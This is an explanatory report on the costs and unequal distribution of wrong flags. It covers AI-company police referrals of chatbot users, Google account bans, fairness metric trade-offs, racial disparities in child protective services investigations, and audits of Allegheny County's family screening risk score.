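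EFF, a digital rights group, thinks Google may have wrongly accused hundreds or thousands of people of child abuse, but nobody outside the company can check. In 2021 Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). If 99.9 percent of those closures were correct, about 270 were wrong. For thousands to be wrong, Google's error rate would have to be at least 0.7 percent, which is plausible because some innocent photographs show exactly what the software is meant to detect.

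Closing an account can also hurt people who are not suspected of anything. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Triggers Family-Wide Account Ban After Minor's Misuse* (2026) summarizes reports from Britain that Google suspended a whole family's accounts after a 14-year-old behaved inappropriately while using its chatbot on a shared tablet. The family reportedly lost access to important business and academic files. Google disputes the extent of the bans. Even if Google was right to flag the teenager, the parents would have been penalized for something they had not done.

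### Arrests after conversations with a chatbot

The most fully reported police referral by an AI company was not a false positive. It concerned a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. After his girlfriend left him in March 2026, he told ChatGPT he would kill her by the end of the month, and described waiting for her with flowers and a gun in the parking lot of her gym. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the messages to the local sheriff's office. 凤凰网's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account based on reporting by the Palm Beach Post, reports that detectives compared the chats with texts he had sent the woman. He had kept contacting her through temporary numbers after she tried to block him. Deputies arrested him on 29 May.

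A US man arrested after OpenAI reported him spent two days in jail and got out on $100,000 bail. His employer dismissed him in June after learning of the charges. He later pleaded guilty to three charges, and the judge withheld a formal finding of guilt and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). He had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer said he owned no guns, as 박 (2026) reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

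Jail and bail came before any court had heard all the evidence, and the employer acted on the charges. A harmless person arrested over a chat they never meant could lose their job just as quickly, and might not get it back if later acquitted.

The comparison with the text messages would have protected a harmless man. If he had only been venting, detectives would have found no threats to the woman herself and no attempts to get around her blocks. But that check works only if the chat is about someone the police can ask. When a user rants about the world in general, there may be nobody to ask, and the officers have only the chat and whatever the user tells them at the door.

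OpenAI reported the Brazilian farmer, and Anthropic reported the man in San Francisco and the woman in Lee County. It is unknown whether their cases have ended or, if so, how.

There appears to be no well-documented case of police visiting a chatbot user after a company's report and then clearing that person. This is only weak evidence that such visits are rare, because reporters usually find these stories through arrest reports and court files, and a visit that clears the user creates neither. News outlets have described the outcomes of only a handful of OpenAI's referrals.

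### How much a cleared flag costs

Most flags presumably end with a reviewer dismissing them, which does little harm to users who never find out. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, CPS screened out about 70 percent of reports. Some of those families got a visit from a support worker or the police, but the rest heard nothing and often never learned that anyone had reported them. A family that doesn't know about a report has no reason to fear the school or hide things from the doctor. Likewise, a novelist who doesn't know that a reviewer read and dismissed their chat will go on writing the novel.

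A wrong flag still intrudes on the person's privacy and leaves a record. In 2025 Anthropic's privacy rules allowed it to keep conversations flagged as violations for up to two years, and the safety scores attached to them for up to seven. Records can also leak. When journalists asked the Vancouver schools for information about their monitoring, the schools accidentally sent them almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents. *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that the files had no password, so anyone with the link could read them. Monitoring software had gathered the most private things students wrote, and a leak would do the same harm even if an adult had dismissed the alert as groundless.

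People who do find out they were flagged have very different experiences. A Vancouver student named Bryn had to go to the principal's office after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. She was glad the school was being careful but thought it could be "a bit much". A counselor in the same district said even false alarms gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know. A meeting like that does little harm, and it might help a lonely student.

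The mothers in Fong's study also had their cases closed, and many stayed afraid. Their investigators could have taken their children, whereas the counselor could offer Bryn a conversation. The harm to someone who is cleared seems to depend heavily on what the person who cleared them could have done instead. An AI company employee who reads a chat and dismisses the flag could have banned the user or called the police, but the user never faces that employee. An officer at the door is much closer to Fong's investigators, even if the visit lasts ten minutes and the officer leaves satisfied.

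Treating a wrong police referral as a hundred times as bad as a cleared flag is too crude. It probably overstates the harm to users who never find out they were referred, unless the record leaks or counts against them later. It may understate the harm of the worst referrals, since a needless arrest that loses someone their job could easily be a hundred times as bad as a needless ten-minute visit, and both count as wrong referrals.

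## When an uneven share of wrong flags is unjustified

A group with more members who are dangerous will get more flags. It is less obvious why its harmless members should also be flagged more often, and most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from child protection.

### Disparity, unwarranted disparity and disparate impact

A disparity is any difference between groups in how often their members are reported, flagged or investigated. It is unwarranted if it remains between people who pose the same real risk. Disparate impact is a legal term for when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification.

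In an invented example, a school district tells teachers to call the child abuse hotline about any pupil who misses ten days of a term without a doctor's note. Parents neglect 50 of the 1,000 pupils on the district's east side and 100 of the 1,000 on its west side.

| | East side | West side, clinic open | West side, clinic closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on neglected pupils | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
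| Reports on other pupils | 19 of 950 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 54 of 900 (6%) |
| All reports | 49 | 78 | 114 |

While the west side has a clinic, teachers report 78 pupils there and 49 in the east. This disparity is warranted because a neglected pupil is as likely to be reported in the west as in the east, and the same is true of a pupil whose parents are doing nothing wrong. Then the clinic closes, and sick children in the west can no longer easily get a note. The west now has 65 more reports than the east. Of these, 29 reflect real neglect, and the other 36 are unwarranted because they result from the missing clinic.

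The rule doesn't mention race, but if most west-side families are Black, a regulator applying the disparate impact doctrine would ask whether the district needs the doctor's note and whether a less harmful rule would work as well. If a call home from the school nurse would identify the sick children, the district would struggle to defend its rule. If nothing else works, the rule may be lawful even though the disparity is unwarranted. If the two sides have the same racial mix, the west-side families are just as badly off but have no claim of racial discrimination.

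Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* that federal guidance from 2016 applied this doctrine to CPS, both at the hotline and during investigations, because the agencies receive federal money. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to make enforcing the doctrine a low priority. Even without that order, the guidance would not cover a chatbot company that receives no federal funding.

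### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

A flagging system could treat two groups equally by being equally precise for both, meaning that its flags are equally likely to be correct. It could also make mistakes about both at the same rates, so that harmless people have the same chance of a wrong flag and dangerous people the same chance of detection. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that an imperfect system cannot do both if the share of dangerous people differs between the groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016.

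The result follows from counting. Let p be the base rate and the detection rate be the share of dangerous people whom the system flags. The correct flags, as a share of the whole group, are p × detection rate. Precision fixes how many wrong flags come with each correct one, and dividing the wrong flags by the harmless share of the group, 1 − p, gives:

false positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−precision)/precision × detection rate

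If two groups have the same precision and detection rate, the group with the higher p must have the higher false positive rate. Here is the calculation for two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.5 and a detection rate of 0.8.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people | 100 | 200 |
| Harmless people | 900 | 800 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 160 |
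| False positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

A harmless person in the group with the higher base rate is 2.25 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a harmless person in the other group, even though their behavior is no different. The operator can truthfully reply that half of its flags are correct in each group.

The operator could equalize the error rates instead. If it wrongly flags 8.9 percent of harmless people in both groups and still catches 80 percent of dangerous ones, precision in the higher-risk group rises to 69 percent. A flagged person in the lower-risk group is then more likely to be innocent than a flagged person in the higher-risk group, so a reviewer who treats all flags alike will be harder on flagged people in the lower-risk group than the evidence warrants. The operator could also equalize both precision and the false positive rate, but this would cut detection in the higher-risk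 group from 80 to 36 percent. If dangerous people mostly harm those close to them, the community spared from wrong flags would also suffer most of the harm from the missed cases.

When danger is very rare and precision and detection stay the same, the false positive rate is nearly proportional to the base rate. In the invented chatbot example, the company referred ten harmless users in every million to the police. In a group with twice the share of planners, it would refer about twenty. But nobody knows the base rate for any group of chatbot users, so a company that found such a gap could not yet use the theorem to justify it.

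Mathematics alone cannot settle which kind of equality to prefer. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) asked 12 parents and social workers which they preferred, using the kind of risk score that Allegheny County's hotline workers see. The participants slightly preferred equal error rates to either ignoring race and other sensitive traits or giving each group the same share of high-risk predictions. Both alternatives have known weaknesses. A zip code can stand in for race after a designer removes race from the data, and a system can equalize the share of high-risk predictions by flagging people in one group at random. A slight preference among 12 people is weak evidence, and the participants rarely agreed on whether two particular families deserved the same treatment.

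### How often CPS investigates Black and white children

A study by Hyunil Kim and colleagues, summarized in WashU's *1 in 3 children investigated for abuse/neglect by 18*, found that child protective services investigates about 37 percent of American children at least once before they turn 18. The figure is 53 percent for Black children, 28 percent for white children and about 10 percent for Asian and Pacific Islander children.

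The researchers used records from 2003 to 2014 to estimate the rate of first investigations at each age, then combined those rates into the risk for an imaginary child who grows up under them. This method can overstate the risk if the system is shrinking or the records miss earlier contacts. Doyle, Emanuel and Eyzaguirre, in *Cumulative Risks of Foster Care Placement for U.S. Children*, found that it gave a foster care risk 16.7 percent higher than the risk found by following real children from birth. If investigations were overstated by as much, the figure for Black children would be about 45 percent instead of 53. The rates have also been falling. Duke SSRI's *Cumulative Risks of Child Welfare System Involvement in the United States* (2026) puts the risk for all children at 32.2 percent by 2023, with American Indian, Alaska Native and Black children at highest risk of contact with the system.

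*Contact with Child Protective Services is pervasive but unequally distributed* (Edwards, Wakefield and colleagues, 2021) makes similar estimates for the 20 most populous counties, using records from 2014 to 2018. A coding error made the first figures too high. Correcting it lowered the estimate for Black children in Los Angeles from 72 to 58 percent, according to NCCPR's *“Pervasive,” “ubiquitous,” “extremely high”* (2021). In the corrected version, the risk for Black children ranges from about 33 percent in King County (Seattle) to about 63 percent in Maricopa County (Phoenix), and it exceeds 50 percent in 11 of the 20 counties. The risk is mostly between 15 and 35 percent for White children and between 25 and 40 percent for Hispanic children.

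Risk also varies greatly by place. A Black child in King County faces about the same risk as the average child in the typical large county. Investigators' findings vary even more. Detroit's county confirms maltreatment for nearly ten times the share of children that King County does.

These rates don't show how much of the racial gap is unwarranted. Kim and colleagues point out that 30 to 40 percent of people in national surveys recall maltreatment in childhood, which is close to the share whom CPS investigates. That similarity doesn't establish that CPS is mostly finding the right families, because the two groups may contain different people. Investigators also find Black children to be victims more often than white children, at rates of 12.1 and 6.6 per 1,000 in 2022, according to a federal table, *FAM7.A Child maltreatment*. That ratio, 1.8, is almost the same as the 1.9 for lifetime investigations,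 so most of the gap seems to arise before an investigator reaches the home.

### Comparing children at the same risk in Michigan

Baron and colleagues compared Black and white children in Michigan who faced the same risk of further maltreatment. They measured that risk by whether CPS would investigate the child again within six months if the child stayed at home.

Nobody can observe how a child whom CPS removes would have fared at home. Baron and colleagues got around this problem by comparing workers who handle similar families, as the removal studies do. They could include screeners because Michigan's hotline routes each call to the screener who has been waiting longest. Some workers' cases almost never end in removal. Nearly all of those children stay home, where later investigations are visible, and they are representative of other workers' cases because they were assigned more or less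 by chance. The researchers plotted later investigations against removals for each worker and extended the line to zero removals. This gave them the average risk for each race, which they used to calculate how screeners and investigators treated children at equal risk.

They applied the method to 206,570 hotline calls from 2017 to 2019 and 244,576 investigations from 2008 to 2019. The white children were at slightly higher risk. In the hotline calls, an estimated 14.1 percent of the white children would face another investigation within six months if left at home, compared with 12.9 percent of the Black children. If workers had treated children at the same risk alike, they would have investigated and removed slightly more of the white children.

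The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means Black children were more likely than white children at the same risk to go on to the next stage.

| Decision | All children | Children whom CPS would investigate again | Children whom it would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener sends the call to an investigator | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Investigator has the child removed | 1.7 | 5.8 | 0.8 (not significant) |
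| Removal, counted from the original call | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 (not significant) |

A call about a Black child was 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than a call about a white child at the same risk. The gap was 1.1 percentage points, which is large because removals are rare. Investigators accounted for 81 to 87 percent of it and screeners for the rest.

The hotline, however, is the most important stage for wrong flags. The families in the last column are the closest to harmless, and investigators removed few children of either race from them. But screeners sent more of the Black families to be investigated, about 52 more for every 1,000 calls. A company that audited only its police referrals could similarly miss that its staff read some groups' private conversations more often than others'.

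Among high-risk children, the result is harder to interpret. Investigators removed 13.4 percent of the Black children and 7.6 percent of the white children. White investigators, who made up 86 percent of the workforce, were more likely to remove Black children, while Black investigators were more likely to remove white children. Baron and colleagues suggest that investigators give families of their own race the benefit of the doubt. They also think the lower removal rate may disadvantage white children, because earlier research in Michigan found that removal helped children whose cases were a close call. They estimate that lowering the removal rate for Black children to match the rate for white children would widen the racial gap in adult convictions by 10 percent. That conclusion depends on removal being good for these children. Doyle, one of the five researchers, had found that it harmed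 similar children in Illinois. If the same were true in Michigan, the higher removal rate would disadvantage Black children.

Using later investigations to measure risk could hide some of the bias. If neighbors and teachers report Black families more readily, Black children will look riskier than they are, and the true unwarranted disparity will be larger than the estimate. Baron and colleagues got similar results with other measures, such as a later substantiated report, although the first investigator may influence those measures. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, a follow-up by the same team, found that investigators record the wrong race for 8 to 9 percent of children, and that these errors hide about 24 percent of the unwarranted disparity in removals.

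### Does the gap follow need?

The Michigan study covers only calls that were made, so it leaves out how people decide whether to call. Screeners there sent 63 percent of calls about Black children and 58 percent of calls about white children to an investigator, a ratio of about 1.1. Unless Michigan is unusual, that is far too small to explain why Black children nationally are 1.9 times as likely to be investigated, so most of the gap must come from the calls. Either Black children need protection more often, or people are quicker to report Black families.

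Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement*, argue that calls to child protective services (CPS) reflect need. They reasoned that if bias inflated reports on Black children, the racial gap in reports should be larger than the gap in hardships and injuries that CPS has no part in recording. They compared the two gaps in national data from 2005 to 2019.

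| Measure | Black rate ÷ white rate | Hispanic rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to CPS | Under 2 | About 1 |
| Social risks, such as child poverty and teenage births | 2 to about 3 | About 1.5 to more than 4 |
| Harms, such as infant deaths and homicides | Mostly above the ratio for reports | About 1 |

The gap between Black and white children was smaller in reports than in every social risk and every harm except accidental deaths, where it was about the same. The Black-white ratio for deaths in CPS's own records was a little above 2.5. Drake and colleagues also found that, once CPS had accepted a report in 2017, Black children had 18 percent lower odds than white children of a substantiated report and 22 percent lower odds of entering foster care, after adjusting for age, sex, type of allegation, who reported it and local income. Ten years earlier, their odds of entering foster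 care had been 21 percent higher.

Drake and colleagues conclude that the nation should address segregation and poverty. They warn that cutting CPS contact without doing so could leave abused Black children without help. The child deaths are their best evidence, since a death is much harder to overlook or invent than neglect.

The social risks are weaker evidence. Hispanic children were more than twice as likely as white children to be poor, yet they suffered the listed harms and were the subject of CPS reports at about the same rate, so poverty doesn't lead to maltreatment at a fixed rate. Some of the harms, such as very premature birth, are also poor evidence of how parents treat their children.

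A bigger limitation is that group totals can't show whether CPS investigated the right families. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 white children and 25 of every 1,000 Black children are maltreated. CPS investigates the families of 50 white and 95 Black children per 1,000, and these include every maltreated child. The gap in investigations, 1.9 to 1, is smaller than the gap in need, 2.5 to 1. But CPS has needlessly investigated the families of 40 of the 990 white children who were not maltreated and 70 of the 975 Black children who were not, or 4.0 and 7.2 percent. Among children who were not maltreated, Black children are therefore 1.8 times as likely as white children to have their families investigated. This disparity would remain even if Drake and colleagues were right that CPS does not overreact to Black children *as a group*.

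Whether such a burden is unjustified depends partly on whether callers and screeners could have recognized the harmless families. The Michigan results suggest that screeners could have done better, because they sent more Black families to investigators even where the risk was the same. The evidence on callers is thinner. Baron and colleagues cite research suggesting that medical staff are more likely to report a Black child than a white child with equally severe injuries. Sheely, Edwards and Fong argue that hospitals, schools and the police expose families to unequal risks of a report, depending on the children's ages and race. Neither source shows how much of the national gap comes from callers' bias.

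The two research teams also disagree about what happens after an investigation begins. Using rougher national data, Baron and colleagues estimated that investigators removed Black children 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points more often than white children at the same risk. Drake and colleagues found lower odds of removal for Black children in recent years. One reason may be that Drake's team compared children with similar recorded characteristics, while Baron's compared children with similar later outcomes. Baron's method seems better for detecting unwarranted disparity, because two children of the same age with the same type of allegation can be in very different danger.

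In the randomized trial by Grimon and Mills, teams without a risk score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers accounted for underlying risk. Teams with the score investigated fewer of the Black children it rated as low-risk, and the researchers could not detect an offsetting rise in harm. But only about 190 of the 4,681 children in the sample, or 4 percent, were Black, so the trial could easily have missed a modest increase. Simulations based on Michigan schools support Drake's warning about lost protection, since cutting reports across the board generally did more harm than good. These findings are compatible because CPS may be able to spare low-risk Black families safely if it can identify them, while an across-the-board cut would also leave out children in danger.

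### Poverty and disability

Poverty may explain more of who gets investigated than race does, but the national records can't be used to test this because they don't include family income. Drake and colleagues instead used the median income of households of the child's race in the same county. In St. Louis County, Missouri, that was $43,801 for Black households and $77,989 for white ones, so their method would count a poor white family there as comfortably off.

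Children in poor families are maltreated more often, at three to nine times the rate of children in economically secure families, according to research cited in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Child Abuse Identification and Inpatient Treatment*. Even at the low end of that range, equal precision and equal detection rates conflict sharply with equal rates of wrong flags. Suppose that 2 percent of better-off children and 6 percent of poor children are maltreated, and that a screening system has a precision of 20 percent and a detection rate of 60 percent for both groups. It would wrongly flag 4.9 percent of the better-off families who had done nothing wrong, and 15.3 percent of the poor ones.

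The base rate for poor families also depends on how a state defines neglect. If the law counts an unheated home as neglect, a family that can't pay its gas bill raises the measured rate of maltreatment among the poor, and the higher rate then appears to justify more investigations of poor families. Researchers can argue about whether a higher rate for a racial group is real, but the legal definition itself creates part of the higher rate for poor families.

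The Michigan study can't separate the effects of race and poverty either. It counts a gap as unwarranted whenever children at the same risk get different treatment, even if the screener was reacting to signs of poverty. Adjusting for the child's age, family size, type of allegation and similar details reduced the gap among investigators only from 1.7 to 1.6 points, but the adjustment did not include family income. Federal data also lack detailed information on the reports that hotlines screen out, according to *Medical Professional Reports and Child Welfare System Infant Investigations*, so researchers using them can't tell whether poor families receive more baseless reports that screeners dismiss.

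Disability is different because treating everyone alike can itself produce wrong suspicions. An investigator who takes an unanswered knock as a sign of evasion will wrongly suspect deaf parents more often than hearing ones. Agreeing to text deaf parents first would remove that error without making any child less safe, and courts look for this kind of alternative in a disparate impact inquiry.

Researchers have largely not measured how often such mistakes happen. When the federal government proposed a rule on disability discrimination that affected child welfare, the advocacy group Upturn urged it in comments to address the reporting of families, since being reported is the contact most families have with the system. To make that point, Upturn quoted investigation rates by race, not by disability. None of the large studies of race described here compares disabled with non-disabled parents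 at the same risk. To do so, researchers would need to know which parents are disabled, including those CPS cleared, and many parents would have good reason not to tell an agency that can take their children.

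## What audits of a child-welfare risk score found

Mistakes like the one about deaf parents are hard to study because each investigator makes them separately and rarely writes down why. When an agency uses a formula to judge risk, outsiders can check the formula. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has given researchers, including critics, the records and weights behind its risk score. AI companies are not known to have done the same for the software that flags users for violence.

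### How the score works

State law requires Allegheny County to investigate every allegation of abuse or severe neglect, so the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) score matters only for other reports, such as those about milder neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports the county received in 2017, according to *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) from the county's Department of Human Services (DHS).

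Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), who developed the tool, describe its second version in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The software gathers county records on everyone named in a report, including siblings and other adults in the home. The records cover child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, births, and treatment for mental illness or addiction. The developers started with 451 possible predictors and about 32,000 records of children whom the county investigated between 2010 and 2014. A statistical procedure kept 126 of the predictors and gave each a weight. For each child in a new report, the software adds up the weights that apply and converts the total into a probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years.

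It then ranks that probability against past records to produce a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5 percent of those records, so a child who scores 20 ranks in the top 5 percent. Even so, courts removed fewer than half of the children with a score of 20. What the screener sees depends on the scores and ages of all the children in the household, under rules that the county has changed several times. These were the rules in April 2024:

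| Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| At least one scores 18 or more, and at least one is under 16 | A "high-risk" label without a number | Investigate |
| All score 12 or less, and all are at least 7 | A "low-risk" label without a number | Do not investigate |
| Any other combination | The highest score of any child | None |

Supervisors can override either default but must give written reasons for not investigating a high-risk household. Investigators never see the score. In 2019 the high-risk rule applied to 24 percent of reports.

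### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The developers could not train the model on abuse itself because nobody has a reliable record of which children suffer it. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that true maltreatment rates are "very difficult, if not impossible, to determine". The model therefore predicts a decision that caseworkers and judges will make. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as estimating the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Another version of the page more accurately describes it as predicting "future involvement in child welfare".

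Suppose investigators visit 1,000 poor families and 1,000 better-off ones, and 50 children in each group are in equal danger. Courts remove 40 of the poor children but only 25 of the others, because better-off families more often have a relative with a spare room. A model trained on these removals would rate the poor children 60 percent riskier, although the danger is the same. Screeners who followed the model would investigate more poor families, courts would remove more of their children, and the next version of the model would be trained on those removals.

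Bias enters this cycle through uneven removal decisions and through the records that investigations leave behind. Earlier hotline reports count in the score even when investigators did not substantiate them. Investigating one group more often does not start the cycle by itself. The developers trained the model only on children the county had investigated, so extra investigations add to both the number of removals and the number of children in the training data.

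The developers found a worse version of this problem in their original tool, which also predicted whether someone would report a child again after the county declined to investigate. High scores sometimes reflected custody disputes, in which the same people kept calling. Racial disparity was also greatest at the reporting stage, so the predictions gave Black children too much weight. The county dropped this part of the model in 2018. It defends predicting removal on the grounds that a judge decides each case and lawyers represent all the parties, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. Removal is therefore a better target than repeat calls, but judges mostly rule on cases the agency chose to bring.

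Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the score to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital to test whether it tracks real harm. The table shows the odds of a later hospital visit for high-risk children relative to other children, where 1 means no difference.

| Reason for the visit | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury suggesting abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
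| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The links with injury are evidence that the score measures more than the agency's habits. They are weaker for Black children, whose scores may partly reflect heavier contact with public agencies. As a check, the developers also tested cancer, which maltreatment doesn't cause, and reported no strong link. That is true for all children together, but among children who were not Black, the link with cancer was about as strong as the link with abusive injury. The cancer estimate is imprecise, but some of the hospital evidence may still reflect poor health in these families, or how often they use the hospital, rather than how parents treat their children.

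### What the ACLU tested

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published an audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, with the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). The county gave the auditors anonymized records with about 800 variables, covering roughly the same reports from 2010 to 2014 that the developers had used. It also gave them the weights of several versions of the model and three months of real scores from early 2021. The auditors mostly tested the version in use in July 2021, which they call V2.1. The county had moved to a third version by the time they published, but they believed that several of the design choices they criticized were still in place. They asked the county for comment twice and had received none by publication.

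The auditors objected to giving a whole household one score. In their example, a 5-year-old named in a report lives with siblings aged 10 and 15, and the children score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The county could show the screener all three scores, or only the 5 that belongs to the child the caller is worried about. Under its actual rules, the 15-year-old's score makes the household high-risk, and the default is to investigate. Without the oldest child, the household's score would be 10 and the screener would decide freely, since the 5-year-old is too young for the low-risk rule.

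The county counts the teenager because its staff had to assess every child in a household long before the tool existed, and because a caller may not know which child is in danger. But using the highest score in the household makes large families look riskier. Fifteen percent of children's records have scores of 18 to 20. If siblings' scores were independent, 15 percent of one-child families would have a child in that range, compared with 39 percent of three-child families. The real increase is smaller because siblings share parents and much of their history.

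The ACLU calculated that the county's rules would have labeled 33 percent of Black households high-risk and 20 percent of other households. It counted a household as Black if the records listed at least one person in it as Black. Family size did not explain the gap, because Black households had higher scores on average than other households of the same size. When the auditors scored children individually, the two groups received most scores at similar rates, except for scores of 1 and 20. Much of the gap therefore seems to appear when the software gives a household the highest score of any child in it.

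The household rule also affects how accurate the tool appears. The developers had mainly tested whether each child's own score predicted that child's removal, but the county uses one score per household. The auditors compared six methods, each combining a way to present scores with a way to count removals. The developers' method often gave the best results, and methods closer to the county's practice sometimes showed lower accuracy, more false positives and larger racial gaps.

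The auditors also criticized the use of jail, probation and behavioral health records. A juvenile probation record for anyone in the household can raise a child's score, however old the case is. These records appeared in 27 percent of reports on Black households and 9 percent of reports on others. HRDAG's own account, *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, lists race among the inputs. The county leaves race out of the model, but records like these can carry much of the same information as race.

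Behavioral health records can count against people with disabilities. The auditors found pairs of people whose data were identical except that one had an alleged abuser with a behavioral health record. That person's score was 0 to 3 points higher. Three points are enough to move a child from 15 to 18, where investigation becomes the default. The records come from public services, so a mother treated through a county program may have one while a mother who pays a private therapist does not.

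A parent who has ever been in the county jail keeps that mark permanently, even if a court never convicted them. The mark appeared in 65 percent of reports on Black households and 40 percent of reports on others. By contrast, the county explained in 2019 that state rules required it to delete unfounded hotline reports after a year and 120 days, at which point the software could no longer use them. That protection may have weakened, because a 2018 state law lets counties keep records that the statewide database has deleted.

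### Retraining without the disputed records

The auditors then retrained the model without some of these records. They judged the results by the area under the curve (AUC), the measure the developers had used. The AUC is the chance that a randomly picked child whom a court later removed has a higher risk estimate than a randomly picked child whom a court did not remove. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The developers had reported an AUC of 0.76 for their second version, with 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others.

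On the auditors' data, the full model had an AUC of 0.739. The AUC was 0.737 when the juvenile probation records were removed, and the same when the permanent marks were removed. Each of these smaller models would rank about 737 of every 1,000 pairs correctly, instead of 739. Removing the behavioral health records, or all three sets at once, lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. By the county's own measure, the model would have performed almost as well without the most contested records.

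Dropping the probation records cut the share of affected households labeled high-risk by more than 10 percent, but dropping the permanent marks narrowed the racial gap less than the auditors' criticism might suggest. Among households with five or more people, the full model recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the permanent marks, the gap was still 15.6 points. The model could still use other records that differ by race, such as earlier contact with child protection, and the household rule was unchanged.

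The AUC averages over all pairs of children, so a change could matter more among children who score near 18, where the default changes, than the average shows. The AUC also rises when a model predicts removals correctly, including unfair ones, so dropping a record that predicted only unfair removals would lower the AUC but improve the tool.

### The county's defense

The county's strongest argument is that screening was flawed before it introduced the score. Its screeners could already look up most of these records but had no consistent way of weighing them. They investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, although only 1 percent of those investigations led to a removal within two years. They also declined to investigate one in four of the children the model would have sent to an investigator. In an AP investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished, Erin Dalton, director of the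 county's human services department, argued that workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

The 48 percent figure is the most relevant to harmless families, because most of the lowest-risk families probably gained little from a visit. The figure for the highest-risk children is less persuasive, because the model defined who was high-risk and the county then used later removals and repeat reports as evidence that the model was right.

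The same problem affects a California comparison that Allegheny County DHS cited in 2024. A similar model and a checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand each flagged the 7 percent of children it rated riskiest. Of the children the model flagged, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of those the checklist flagged. The model was clearly better at predicting what the agency would do. It may also have been better at finding children in danger, but the comparison can't establish that.

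Before launching the tool, Allegheny County commissioned an independent ethical review from two academics, Tim Dare in New Zealand and Eileen Gambrill in California. The review appears in the county DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). Dare and Gambrill found the tool ethically appropriate if the county met conditions including staff training, continued monitoring, and enough money for services that work. They reasoned that screeners would make errors with or without the tool, so the fair question is which method makes fewer. They added that families face a real burden when an agency wrongly treats them as a risk.

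Dare and Gambrill also considered the danger of biased data. Police who stop more young Black men make more arrests among them, and software trained on those arrests will recommend more stops. Dare and Gambrill thought the AFST was different because a high score leads to an investigation, in which investigators can learn a family's real situation and offer help. This argument is weak if families experience the investigation itself as a punishment, as many of the mothers Fong interviewed did. Dare and Gambrill also wanted rules on using information about relatives who were not the subject of the call. The county replied that it did not consider consent or privacy a relevant concern, since its screeners could already see all the data.

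### What changed after the tool arrived

The county paid Stanford researchers to evaluate the tool's effects. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool came into use with about 34,000 reported afterward. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action or somebody reported the child again within 60 days. By that standard, accuracy improved, but the gain faded, and faded faster for Black children. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. The scores did not make individual screeners noticeably more consistent, though only 11 screeners had handled enough reports to be included.

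In its summary of the evaluation, the county wrote that the tool had not increased the rate of investigations. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince wrote in the evaluation that the rate had been falling and that the tool, along with related policy changes, halted the fall, especially for Black children and teenagers. If the rate would otherwise have kept falling, the tool and policy changes led to additional investigations.

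A second Stanford evaluation, summarized in Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), covered the third version of the tool. Screeners investigated fewer low-risk children and more high-risk ones, and the overall chance of investigation rose by 2 percentage points. The summary reports that the tool and related changes eliminated 32 percent of the racial gap in investigations and all of the gap in removals, but neither result was statistically significant. The one significant result was a 92 percent reduction in the racial gap in how often the county opened a case for services. The later period included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes comparison with 2015 difficult.

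*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, July 2026) is the most detailed study of race. It covers 79,725 reports, made between 2010 and 2019, that screeners were free to dismiss. Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated reports on Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports on white children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterward, and by more among the highest-risk reports. Unwarranted disparity, estimated with a method similar to the Michigan study's, fell from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. The gap in removals narrowed by 1.7 points, though the evidence for that is weaker.

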